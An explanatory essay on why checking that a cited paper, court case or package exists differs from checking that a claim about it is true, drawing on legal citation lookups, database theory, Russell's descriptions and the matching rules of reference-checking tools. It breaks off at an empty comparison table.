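# Checking That Something Exists, as a Separate Problem from Checking That a Claim Is True

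## What is the difference between checking that a thing exists and checking that a claim is true?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes name scientific papers, court cases, software packages, functions or web addresses that do not exist. Lawyers have filed briefs citing decisions that no court issued, and programmers have copied code that imports packages nobody had published. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that covers any fluent, plausible output that is false or invented, including wrong dates, misread studies and bad arithmetic. Invented names are an unusual kind of hallucination because somebody usually keeps a list of the real ones. A reader can look up a case to check that it exists, but to check a claim about what it decided, they have to read it, and may still disagree with another reader.

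Anyone who names a paper or a package makes an *existence claim*, usually implied, that the named thing is real. An *existence check* tests that claim by looking for the thing in a *registry*, a list or database devoted to things of that kind. An *identifier* is the string that picks out a single entry in a registry, such as a package name or the volume and page of a court decision. It *resolves* when looking it up leads to an entry or a page. A *support check* tests whether a real source supports the statement a writer has attached to it.

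### One sentence, four questions

Free Law Project is an American nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, its manual for a service that looks up citations automatically, uses a sentence about a famous Supreme Court case as an example. The sentence names the case, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, gives "576 U.S. 644" in brackets, and says the decision "established the right to marriage among same-sex couples". The part in brackets is the identifier, which points to page 644 of volume 576 of the United States Reports, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. A reader has to find out four things to know whether to trust the sentence.

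| Stage | Question | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Is there an entry at volume 576, page 644? | One lookup |
| Matches | Is that entry *Obergefell v. Hodges*? | Comparing the entry with the name in the sentence |
| Supports | Did the Court hold this in the opinion? | Reading the opinion |
| Is true | Is the statement correct as law today? | Later legal history, and judgment |

The lookup service checks whether a citation exists. It picks the citation out of the sentence, searches for it among about 18 million others, and returns the matching record with the status code 200, the web's usual signal for success. For "1 U.S. 200", another example in the manual, it returns 404, "not found". The test uses only characters 22 to 34 of the sentence, twelve characters out of 92. It doesn't use the case name before them or the legal statement after them.

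So a writer could put any other case name before the same numbers and the lookup would still succeed. Language models do make this kind of error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study of invented legal citations, gives the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that place in the Federal Reporter is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Catching the error requires comparing the cited name with the name in the record, and a program can do most of that work.

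Whoever writes a rule for matching citations to records usually has to decide how much difference to allow, because names and dates can vary harmlessly. The title page of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) lists four lawsuits, from Ohio, Tennessee, Michigan and Kentucky, which the Court decided together. A program that required the full title would reject the commonly used short name. The federal government's publishing site also generates ready-made citations for the decision, some dated 2014 and others 2015, though the Court ruled on 26 June 2015. A loose rule would accept these variations, but it would also let some wrong cases through.

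To check whether the Court held what the sentence attributes to it, someone has to read the opinion. Justice Kennedy wrote for the Court that "same-sex couples may exercise the fundamental right to marry". The same opinion also contains the words "a State has no constitutional obligation to license same-sex marriages", but there Kennedy is describing the appeals court's ruling, which the Supreme Court reversed. A search for matching words finds both passages, so the reader has to work out whose view each one reports.

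The verb "established" is also ambiguous. Kennedy recounts that the highest court of Massachusetts held in 2003 that the state's constitution guaranteed same-sex couples the right to marry. If "established" means that *Obergefell* was the first American decision to recognize the right, the opinion contradicts the sentence. If it means that the decision made the right binding on every state, the opinion supports it. Even then, a strict reader might object that Kennedy refused to treat the case as a request for a new "right to same-sex marriage" and relied instead on the existing right to marry, which the Court found could not exclude these couples. Most lawyers would probably accept the sentence, but that depends on a judgment about what the word means, which no database entry can settle.

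Whether the statement is correct as law today depends on events after June 2015, which the opinion cannot cover. *Obergefell* itself overruled *Baker v. Nelson*, a one-line 1972 decision that had gone the other way. *Baker* is still in the United States Reports, at volume 409, page 810, so a citation to it resolves and the name matches. An accurate description of what the Court decided there would also pass a support check, but anyone who cited it as current law would be wrong.

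In November 2025 the Court turned down a petition from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk, to overrule *Obergefell*. Howe reports in *Supreme Court declines to hear case on constitutionality of same-sex marriage* that the justices gave no explanation, as is usual with such refusals. The refusal therefore left the ruling in force without restating or endorsing it. The ruling still stood in June 2026, when The Advocate covered its eleventh anniversary in *Marriage equality turns 11 as conservatives renew their attacks* (2026).

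Commercial legal databases try to help with this last question by attaching warning labels to cases. A copy of the U.S. Supreme Court opinion printed from one of them, Lexis, in October 2020 carries the label "Caution" above the case name, although the decision was binding on every state at the time. Such a label gives a lawyer a reason to read the later cases, but the lawyer still has to decide how they affect the decision.

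The existence check and the truth check can give opposite results. If "576 U.S. 644" is replaced with "1 U.S. 200", the existence check fails, but the statement about marriage is still true. If *Baker* is cited as current law, every check passes except the one for truth. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to distrust the citation, and perhaps the care of whoever wrote it, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false. Finding the source provides very little evidence that the claim is true. The stages come in this order mostly for a practical reason, which is that nobody can read an opinion before finding it.

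### The registries

Five kinds of thing come up again and again in discussions of invented names, and each has its own place to look.

| Kind of thing | Usual identifier | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | DOI (digital object identifier) or preprint number | The DOI system, Crossref, OpenAlex, arXiv |
| Court cases | Volume, reporter series and page | CourtListener (free); Westlaw and Lexis (by subscription) |
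| Packages | Package name | PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript |
| Functions | Function name within a package | The package's own code and documentation |
| Web addresses | The address itself | The domain name system for the site, the site's server for the page, web archives for past pages |

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, used the table's four sources for papers to audit the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. Crossref holds the details of works that publishers register through it, OpenAlex is an open index that also covers material without a Crossref DOI, and arXiv hosts preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal. Functions are the exception in the table because no central office registers them. A package's developers decide what functions it contains and can add or remove them with every release, so you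 can only check whether a function exists in a particular version.

The sequence from existence to truth carries over from law to the other kinds, though its steps change somewhat in meaning. Suppose a chatbot recommends a package for reading dates in old documents. A single lookup on PyPI shows whether the name has an entry, but the remaining questions take more than that. Anyone can publish under an unused name, so the entry may not be the software the chatbot described. If it is the right software, it still may not do the job. And if the chatbot called it the best tool available, judging that claim takes someone who has tried the others.

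### Why language models produce names of things that do not exist

A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Its training text contains a vast number of citations and import statements, from which it learns their form. A legal citation, for example, has two parties separated by "v.", then a number, the abbreviation of a reporter series, and another number. For a famous case, the likeliest numbers are also the right ones, because they follow the case's name in many documents. The model may have little to draw on for an obscure case, and it has nothing to draw on for a case that would suit the argument but that no court decided. It still produces numbers, because citations have numbers in those positions. Unless the developers have connected the model to a search tool, it doesn't check any record, and an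 invented citation looks just like a remembered one.

How often models invent citations varies widely between models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests legal question answering in Thai, and in one setting, models must cite statutes from memory. The best models almost never invented a section of law. Within one family of small Thai models, the share of cited sections that were invented ranged from 2 to nearly 24 percent. Across all 33 models, 16,209 of the 19,815 invented citations named a law that is not in the statute book, and the rest attached a nonexistent section to a real law. Two small models produced most of the invented laws, so the total reflects those two more than language models in general.

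The invented items also tend to have real parts. İlter found references in published surveys that combined a real system's acronym with authors who had not written about it, a title that no paper has, and a DOI in the correct form for the conference named. A model that fills each slot with something plausible for the topic would be likely to produce such references. But they are weak evidence about the cause, because İlter points out that an author working from memory, or reference software with faulty data, could produce some of the same errors.

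A design change at FirstPrinciples, an organization that builds AI tools for research, comes closer to testing the mechanism. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi compared two versions of a system that writes physics literature reports. In the older version, a language model wrote the reference list. Of its 725 references, 2 were wholly invented and 10 had smaller faults, such as a wrong DOI. The newer version used fixed rules to build the list from a stored record of the sources. Of its 907 references, none were invented and 2 had smaller faults. The fall from two invented references to zero could easily be luck. The drop in all faults, from 12 to 2, is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single run of each version. The drop also has a simple explanation, since a program that copies entries from a record doesn't have to guess missing details.

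### Who keeps the stages apart, and why

İlter says most directly that makers of checking tools must distinguish existence checks from support checks. İlter also says that both kinds of check must separate "not found", where every lookup finished without a match, from "not checked", where at least one lookup failed or could not be made. A tool that confuses the two will label real but unlisted work as invented. İlter withdrew the results of an earlier version of the same audit because it had counted references as invented when its own lookups were garbled.

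Sadeghi and Khajavi separate the stages because the failures need different repairs. A reference that does not resolve points to an error in how the system put the citation together, while a reference that resolves to a paper that doesn't support the claim points to an error in how the system used the paper. A single pass-or-fail mark for each citation would hide which error had occurred. The newer version of their system invented no references, but the checker still marked the source as contradicting the claim in 86 of 4,611 claim-source pairs. The checker was itself a language model, so the 86 is an estimate, but even a generous allowance for its mistakes would leave some errors that no lookup could have caught.

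In law, the difference depends on what the checker has access to. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson sort the errors they found in real court filings into five types. A database lookup can identify two of them: a citation to a case that does not exist, and a citation whose numbers belong to a different case from the one named. Identifying the other three requires the opinion itself: a wrong page reference, or pincite, within the right case; a quotation that does not appear in the case word for word; and a real case cited for a proposition it does not support.

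Many court opinions are behind a paywall, and free databases often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. One free web copy of *Obergefell*, for example, reproduces the version the Court issued on the day of the decision, before it had page numbers in the United States Reports. A reader can use that copy to confirm every word of a quotation, but not its page number. People who represent themselves in court without a subscription are the most likely to have this problem.

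None of the five types covers citing an overruled case, such as *Baker v. Nelson*, as current law when the case is real and the description is accurate. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener does not record whether a precedent is still good law, so checking the database would not catch the error either.

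## When can a lookup settle whether something exists?

Researchers who study invented packages and citations often treat existence as the easy part of fact-checking. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Ghostbusters* that "package existence is deterministic", because a name either resolves against the PyPI index or doesn't. They were training two coding models to stop inventing packages, so they had to sort many names into real and invented. Their program collected names from each model's installation commands and from its answers about which packages the code needed. It then looked up each name in a saved copy of the index, so nobody had to read the code or judge whether a package was any good.

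Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same case for scientific citations in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, calling a citation a "uniquely verifiable object". Measuring other kinds of hallucination requires extracting claims from running text, finding evidence about each one and judging whether the evidence supports it. Paying people to do this is expensive, and a language model may add errors of its own. In Zhao and Wang's view, a citation either exists or doesn't, which let their team audit 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. In a Stanford course report, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal also calls the result of checking a citation objective and binary. Goyal adds that human raters are bad at spotting invented references, because a good fake looks right until someone searches for it.

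A lookup may still fail to show whether a given paper exists, as the audit by Zhao and colleagues illustrates. Their first search, in an index they built from two large scholarly databases, found no match for 4.9 percent of the references, or about 5.4 million. Many of these were non-academic sources or references whose titles the software had misread. After the researchers dealt with those cases, 1.54 percent still had no match, and they searched Google Scholar for those. Even then, they didn't call any individual unmatched reference invented. Some references had failed to match before ChatGPT came out, so they treated the earlier rate as their method's normal error and counted only the rise above it. That is a sensible way to estimate a total, but it doesn't show whether a particular reference is real.

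### The closed-world assumption

Concluding "there is no such thing" from "there is no entry" requires an assumption, which database theorists have studied since the 1970s. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry linking Vancouver and Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103 will conclude that the flight doesn't connect them. Reiter calls the assumption behind this conclusion the *closed-world assumption*, under which a statement is false if it is not in the database and does not follow from what is there. Under the *open-world assumption*, it is unknown whether such a statement is true.

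Reiter shows the difference with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. Of the twelve possible pairs, the database lists four, in which a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the open-world reading gives no names, because nothing in the database rules out anyone teaching B. The closed-world reading gives c and d, because it in effect adds the eight missing pairs to the database as negative facts. This is convenient because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Without it, an airline would have to list every route it doesn't fly, and PyPI would have to list every unregistered name, which is impossible.

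Reading an omission as a no depends on a condition that Reiter states: "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school isn't sure whether a teaches C, it can't just leave that pair out. Reiter also found that the assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose an archivist knows that a letter is in one of two boxes, but neither inventory mentions it. Nobody can derive that it is in the first box, so the assumption makes that false, and the same goes for the second box. Together, these conclusions contradict what the archivist knows. Reiter proved that a large class of databases, including plain lists of entries, avoids this problem. Most registries are plain lists, so their main risk is missing information.

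A later abstract, Reiter (1981), *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, states the related assumption that the individuals in a database are "all and only the existing individuals", which fits existence checks even more closely. A missing entry shows that something doesn't exist if the registry contains *all* things of its kind, and an entry shows that something exists if the registry contains *only* real things.

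### Four conditions

A lookup can settle whether something exists only if four conditions hold. First, the registry must be complete, so that it lists all the things of its kind. Second, someone must control what gets into it, so that it lists only those things. Third, each identifier must refer to only one thing, since otherwise the entry may belong to something else. Fourth, records must stay stable over time, so that a lookup today gives the right answer about a name someone wrote last year.

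PyPI is complete in a way that a library catalog can't be, because a package name doesn't exist on PyPI until a developer registers it by uploading something for Python's installer to fetch. The software may exist elsewhere, such as on a company's private server, so the lookup settles only whether people can install something from PyPI under that name at that moment, which is what matters to a programmer about to run an installation command.

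Books, theses and archival records exist before anyone catalogs them, and some are never cataloged. İlter checked 326 doubtful references from survey papers by hand and found 19 real works that were in none of the indexes the audit had searched. Workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from such indexes. The closed-world assumption, that anything missing from an index doesn't exist, would wrongly count all of these works as invented.

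A DOI, like a package name, works only if someone has registered it, but a paper can exist without a registered DOI. The ACM, a large computing society, displays some unregistered identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as if they were DOIs, and these never resolve. İlter found two real papers with such identifiers in the reference lists, so an identifier that fails to resolve doesn't prove that the paper was invented.

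*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large databases of facts, recommends the open-world reading for incomplete collections. Even a database with 500 Bob Dylan songs should answer "maybe" when someone asks whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. It could answer "no" if it listed a different composer for the anthem. A lookup can sometimes rule out a citation in the same way. The location cited for "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" contains a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* This shows that the citation is wrong, though a case with the cited name might exist elsewhere.

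A lookup can also treat only some parts of a database as complete, which *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) calls a partial-closed-world assumption. A citation checker could use arXiv this way. arXiv issues its own preprint numbers, so a number it has never issued is invented or mistyped. But if a conference paper from 1975 isn't on arXiv, that is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist.

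The identifier condition is easy to meet when a registrar assigns the identifiers, as with DOIs, or when a registry allows only one project per name, as PyPI does. Volume and page numbers are a little less reliable, because a single page of the United States Reports can hold several one-line orders like *Baker v. Nelson*, and a checker may need the case name to tell them apart. A package's name in code can also differ from its name in the registry, so a checker has to look up the registry name. For example, programmers install PyYAML but import it as "yaml".

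PyPI has weak control over entry. Anyone can register a package name that language models tend to invent, as attackers do in slopsquatting, and a lookup will then correctly report that the package exists.

Scholarly indexes have a slower version of the problem. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they couldn't link to any real publication. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title, so an invented reference could pass if enough authors copied it. They seem aware of the risk, since they call the ground truth for citations "well-defined for now".

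Records also change. Authors rename preprints, and the arXiv service that İlter used returns only the latest title, so the audit had to compare each reference with the first version's title as well. Otherwise a correct citation to an early version could have looked like a mismatch. Spracklen and colleagues avoided changes during their experiment by using a fixed copy of the PyPI index. This gives the same result for a name every time, but any package added to PyPI after they made the copy would count as invented.

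### Found, not found and not checked

A successful lookup produces a record that anyone can open and compare with the claim, but the value of a failed lookup depends on how complete the registry is. A failure in a nearly complete registry is strong evidence that the item doesn't exist, so *Machine Knowledge* goes too far in repeating the old saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". If an index covers 99 percent of real papers, a search fails for 1 percent of real references and for practically all invented ones, which makes a failure about a hundred times more likely for an invented reference than for a real one.

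It still may not be enough, because invented references can be much rarer than real ones. Let *c* be the coverage of the index and *f* the share of references that are invented, and suppose that an invented reference never matches anything. The share of "not found" results that are really invented is then

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)).

İlter found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in published surveys, which makes *f* about 0.0014. If the index covers 99 percent of real papers, only about one "not found" result in eight would be an invention, and the rest would be real papers. The untrained model in Goyal's report invented about 85 percent of its references, by Goyal's measure. With the same index, more than 99 percent of its "not found" results would be inventions. A failed search is therefore nearly conclusive for raw chatbot output but rather weak evidence for a published bibliography.

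İlter's results for published papers were even weaker than this arithmetic suggests. After a second round of searches, 138 references remained in the "not found" group, but only 7 were fabricated. Another 56 were real works that İlter found by hand, 57 were things like blog posts, reports and theses, and 13 were real works whose entries had been damaged in processing. Two more were real works with altered details, and İlter couldn't settle the last three.

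Goyal's checker also erred toward rejecting references in a small test of 47. It accepted none of the invented ones but rejected about 7.7 percent of the real ones.

A checker also needs a third answer, "not checked", for lookups that never finished. In İlter's audit, DBLP, a computer science bibliography, refused automated requests, and arXiv's title search stopped partway through, which left 23 references unchecked. Counting them as "not found" would have increased the list of suspects from 138 to 161, though none of the 23 turned out to be fabricated. The distinction also helps people choose the next step, since they can retry later when a service is down, but after a completed search it makes more sense to look somewhere else.

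### Proving that a record does not exist

Establishing that a document doesn't exist in an archive can take a lot of work. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps historical archives, warned that chatbots were inventing catalog numbers, document descriptions and entire platforms. According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, staff may fail to find an item because the citation is incomplete, another institution holds the document, or a chatbot made it up. The person asking may have to trace the reference's administrative history to find out which. The ICRC also says that a failed search doesn't mean it is withholding information.

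The Library of Virginia has the same problem. Sarah Falls, its chief of researcher engagement, told Vergano in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A published book leaves traces in library catalogs, reviews and other books' bibliographies, so its absence from all of them is evidence that it doesn't exist. A letter may exist in only one copy, in a folder that the inventory describes only by date range, so it could be there even if the inventory doesn't mention it.

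The library estimates that ChatGPT generates about 15 percent of the reference questions it gets by email. Only some of those contain invented citations, so the figure doesn't measure how many fake records people ask for, but it does give some idea of the load on staff, who can't tell which requests are hopeless until they have looked. The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and to say when a source came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification. That is reasonable, but some searches would then stop when the time ran out, leaving a result somewhere between "not found" and "not checked".

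### Is a reference just a description?

A philosopher might say that existence and truth were never clearly separate. When someone says that a cited paper exists, they are claiming that there is a paper with this author, title and venue, and any part of that claim could be false.

Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions makes the objection precise. In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) analyzes "the author of *Waverley* was a man" as "One and only one entity wrote Waverley, and that one was a man". This replaces the phrase "the author of *Waverley*" with a claim about how many things wrote *Waverley*. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) applies the same analysis to existence, so "the author of *Waverley* exists" means that "x wrote *Waverley*" is true for at least one x and at most one x.

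Russell thought that many names work like this too. He took "Romulus existed" to mean that somebody was called Romulus, killed Remus, founded Rome and fit the rest of the story. It can't be a statement about Romulus himself, he argued, because it would then be meaningless if there had been no such man.

This analysis fits references very well, because saying that a reference exists means saying that exactly one work has the listed author, title, venue and year. On this view, checking that a reference exists means checking whether several small claims are true.

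Taken strictly, the analysis would also imply that a real paper doesn't exist whenever someone got its year wrong, because no work would fit the whole description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) describes a looser version from the philosopher John Searle, in which it may be enough for most of the properties to hold, or a suitably weighted bundle of them. Goyal's checker applies roughly this theory. It gives points for similarity of title, authors and journal and for a close year, with the most weight on the title, and accepts a reference that scores at least 70. Under this formula, a reference with the exact title and year of a real paper would pass even if every author were wrong.

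One objection to Searle, according to the encyclopedia, is that there is no principled basis for choosing which properties matter and how much. İlter's audit had to make such choices. One reference gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and extra words in the title. İlter classed it as fabricated. Another gave the correct number of a paper about power grids, but with a different title and different initials for the authors. İlter classed it as a real work with altered details. Both decisions seem fair to methodical readers who care most about authorship, but someone who cared more about titles could have reversed them, and no lookup could settle who was right.

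The objection is weaker where there is an identifier. Saul Kripke argued that names don't work like descriptions. On his account, someone gives a thing its name, other people pick the name up from them, and it goes on referring to that thing even if everything they believe about it is wrong. Identifiers work in much the same way. An arXiv number still leads to the same paper after its authors change the title. So a checker can ask whether there is an entry under that number without assuming anything about the author, title or venue. The checker needs the description only to decide whether the entry is the work in the reference.

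Even with identifiers, a checker who has only the citation may be unable to tell a mistaken reference from an invented one. Keith Donnellan pointed out that people can use a false description to refer to a real person. If a speaker in court points to the defendant and calls him "the murderer of Smith", listeners will know who is meant even if he is innocent. Similarly, a scholar who misremembers a paper's title can still be referring to the paper they read. A language model may produce exactly the same citation without referring to any particular paper, and we would want to call that an invention rather than a mistake.

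I think the distinction still holds, but as a difference in how much work the checks take rather than a difference in kind. "This paper exists" is shorthand for a few claims that a program can check against a registry, because somebody has already recorded them there. No registry records whether the paper supports the sentence, so someone has to read it. The registry check takes little work and is fairly reliable when the four conditions hold, but the five kinds of thing differ a good deal in which conditions they meet. A function in a fixed version of a package comes closest to meeting all four.

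| Kind of thing | Is the registry complete? | Does the identifier pick out one thing? | Does someone control entry? | Is the record stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | No; indexes miss many theses, reports and workshop papers | Yes for a DOI or preprint number; less surely for a title and author | Partly; publishers register DOIs, but some indexes list works known only from citations | Mostly; preprints can change title |
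| Court cases | The official volumes are, for the cases they print; free databases have gaps | Usually; short orders can share a page | Yes; courts issue the decisions | Yes, once the official volume is out |
| Packages | Yes, for names on PyPI at a given moment | Yes, though the import name may differ | No; anyone can take an unused name | No; developers add and remove packages |
| Functions | Yes, within one version of a package | Yes, given the package and version | Yes; the package's developers decide | Within a version, yes; between versions, no |
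| Web addresses | Only for the present; web archives hold part of the past | Yes, but the page behind the address can change | Partly; each site's owner decides what is on it | No; pages move and disappear |

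## How does a checker decide whether a cited paper exists?

No registry lists every paper, so a checker has to try several and decide how closely a record must match the citation. For example, İlter audited 50 survey papers with a program and published its full algorithm in November 2026. The program first tries the identifiers in a reference, since each should lead to a single record. It searches by title only if the identifiers don't confirm the citation.

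### Reading the reference

Before looking anything up, the program has to separate the references and find the title, DOI and arXiv number in each. İlter read the bibliographies from the LaTeX files (the typesetting code) that authors upload to arXiv. For 38 of the 50 papers, a separate file held the finished reference list, with a clear break between entries.

Most checkers start from a PDF, which stores the positions of characters on a page, so software that extracts the text can lose the spaces between words. An earlier version of İlter's program looked up a real DOI with the word "URL" and a web address stuck to its end, got no result and labeled the DOI a hallucination. The new version ends a DOI at any space, comma, brace or quotation mark, and removes trailing text that begins with "URL" or "http". It also rejects fragments such as "10.48550/ar", which is the beginning of an arXiv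 DOI.

Some tools use a language model to read the references. This handles messy formats better, but the model can introduce errors. Russinovich warns in the *RefChecker* documentation that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, "may hallucinate DOIs" while extracting a bibliography. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a milder problem with their tool, the AtomGPT reference checker. Its language model can split the same citation into fields differently between runs, which sometimes changes the verdict.

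### Looking up the identifiers

If the reference has a DOI, İlter's program sends it to the Handle System, which resolves DOIs from every registration agency. A DOI that resolves may still belong to another paper, so the program also fetches the registered title and compares it with the cited one. If the titles are at least 85 percent similar, the program marks the reference as verified. If they are less than 50 percent similar, it records an identifier mismatch, and if the DOI doesn't resolve, it records an identifier failure. In either case it keeps searching, because people often cite real papers with the wrong identifier. The audit found 41 references to real works with faulty identifiers, and in 30 of them the identifier led to a different work.

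The program then looks up the arXiv number, if there is one, and applies the same 85 percent rule to the title. If that doesn't verify the reference either, the program searches Crossref with the full citation and OpenAlex with the title, and keeps the best match from the two.

### How similar is similar enough?

The percentages come from the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives a common formula for converting this distance into a similarity:

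similarity(*a*, *b*) = 1 − lev(*a*, *b*) / max(|*a*|, |*b*|)

Here lev(*a*, *b*) is the distance between the two strings, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths. Suppose a reference gives the title "neural networks for protein folding" and the closest record is "neural networks for protein binding". Each title has 35 characters, counting spaces, and turning "folding" into "binding" takes three substitutions, so the similarity is 1 − 3/35, or about 91 percent. That is above the threshold, even though the two papers would be about different things.

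İlter added a safeguard against this kind of error after looking at a pilot sample. Every substantive word of five or more letters in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the record, so the missing "folding" should block the match. Authors often drop subtitles, so the program also compares each title with the parts of the other title before and after a colon or question mark. Whenever it can extract a title from the citation, it compares that title only with the titles in records. Otherwise the conference name in a citation could match the record for a whole volume of proceedings.

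The thresholds of 85 and 50 have no special significance; İlter carried them over from the earlier version of the audit. A higher upper threshold would send more real papers with small typing errors to a human reader, while a lower one would let more altered titles through. References between the two thresholds need the most attention. Eight of the 13 fabricated references scored in that range because their titles resembled those of real works.

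After the automatic lookups, each reference gets one of seven outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | References |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a title search confirms the cited work | 8,645 |
| Partial match | The best match is between 50 and 85 percent similar | 277 |
| Grey literature | The reference is to a web page, software, a dataset or something similar | 261 |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its DOI or arXiv number fails or belongs to another work | 41 |
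| Not found | Every lookup finished, and no record was at least 50 percent similar | 37 |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to a different work, and the title search finds no match | 12 |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry had too little text to search | 8 |

İlter hand-checked the 326 references that had partial matches, identifier mismatches or no match. Before that, a second search re-sorted them, which is why its "not found" group had 138 references, compared with 37 in the table.

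The first round never compares authors. If a reference combined a real paper's exact title with invented authors, the program would mark it as verified and nobody would look at it again. The audit could have missed some such references.

### A false paper built around a real method

One survey in the audit cites a paper called "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" and credits it to Zhang, Chen and Zhao. The citation lists the proceedings of EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing, and gives a DOI from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng, Chen and three colleagues published it at a different conference, with a different title and DOI. İlter calls this a *chimeric reference*, a citation that combines plausible details, some from real publications, into a publication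 that doesn't exist.

The reference would pass a quick look, since even the DOI has the right prefix for the conference. A reader who searched for "REPE" would find a real paper on nearly the same subject and might stop checking.

It does worse in the lookups. No paper has the cited title, so the DOI can't lead to one, and the program moves on to the title search. The real title begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners" and ends with "Representation-Level and Prediction-Level Alignment". The two titles share most of that last phrase, but it comes near the start of the false title and at the end of the real one. When similarity is measured by Levenshtein distance, a phrase that has moved adds little to the score. To line up the shared words, the program would have to delete most of the 75 characters before them in the real title and add 51 after them. The similarity is therefore well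 below 50 percent, so the program would treat the real REPE paper as unrelated even if the search returned it.

Finding no match in the indexes is enough to send a reference to human review, but a real paper missing from the indexes could produce the same result. The reviewer has to recognize the acronym in the reference, find the real paper it comes from, and see how the false reference borrows from that paper.

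### A false entry with a correct number

The false Self-Refine entry, which has the correct arXiv number but invented authors, has the opposite problem. The real *Self-Refine* (2023) is about language models that revise their own output, and the false entry adds "with GPT-4" to its title. A checker that tested only whether the number resolves would accept the entry, and a suspicious reader who followed the link would find a real paper called Self-Refine. İlter notes that the identifier, which should expose the false citation, confirms it here.

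İlter's program does compare titles at this step, but the false title comes close to passing. The real title, "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", has 52 characters, and the false ending adds 11. By Abbonato's formula, the similarity is 1 − 11/63, or about 82.5 percent, which makes the reference a partial match. If the false ending had been "for LLMs", the similarity would have been just over 85 percent, and the program would have verified a reference whose listed authors didn't write the paper. The safeguard for substantive words wouldn't have prevented this, because neither added word has five letters.

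### Why comparing authors helps less than it should

İlter's second search checked authors as well as titles. The program took the surnames of the first three authors in the closest record and looked for them in the citation. If the titles were similar but the authors were different, it marked the reference as a suspected chimera. It marked 67 references, of which only four were fabricated. Two of those four were chimeric, out of nine chimeric references in the whole audit. İlter could not trace the other two to any real work.

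Five of the other chimeric references went undetected because searching for their altered titles didn't find the real work. A program can't detect that Zhang, Chen and Zhao didn't write the REPE paper unless it has found that paper. Even then, the mismatch would be less clear because the real authors also include a Chen.

The program classed the last two as title variants because the authors seemed to match and only the title differed. One chimeric reference credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen with a paper on the biases of language models. The paper it resembles is by Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others, so a comparison of the first three surnames finds no difference. Another reference lists both real authors from a paper called CodeMixBench and adds two more. The program checks whether the real authors appear in the citation, so it doesn't treat the extra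 names as a mismatch.

Neralla and colleagues are more optimistic about using author names to detect fabricated references. They tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Among the references with readable author lists, it rated 47 as likely hallucinations, and 45 of those scored below 30 out of 100 for author agreement. Titles were a much weaker clue, with an average similarity of 62 across all 100 references.

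Their result is compatible with İlter's, because the AtomGPT checker compares the cited authors with those of the closest paper it finds. Invented authors lower the score even if that paper is unrelated to the citation. But if a real paper were missing from the index, the checker would also compare its authors with the wrong ones, and the citation would look just as suspicious. Every reference in the test was fabricated, so the test can't show how often this happens.

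The checker scores a reference by weighting the title at 60 percent, the authors at 25 percent and the journal at 15 percent. It labels the reference verified at 80 or above and partial from 60 to 79. A false reference with a real paper's title and journal but entirely invented authors would score 75 and be labeled partial. If the checker can't read the authors at all, it uses the title score in their place, and the same reference would score 100.

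Reading the whole bibliography can reveal patterns that a program checking each reference separately would miss. The two invented co-authors of CodeMixBench appear again on a machine translation paper that İlter couldn't trace. Version 5 of *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models that handle mixed-language text, cites that paper and contains seven of the 13 fabricated references. İlter thinks the repeated names make independent human slips less likely, but says they don't establish the cause.

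### How the current tools differ

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares five open tools: CheckIfExist, HalluCiteChecker, Hallucinator, HalRef and RefChecker. The table adds the AtomGPT checker and two systems that rely more on language models, CiteCheck and CiteAudit. Semantic Scholar, which appears in most rows, is the Allen Institute for AI's free index of more than 200 million papers.

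| Tool | Where it looks | What it compares | Result if nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
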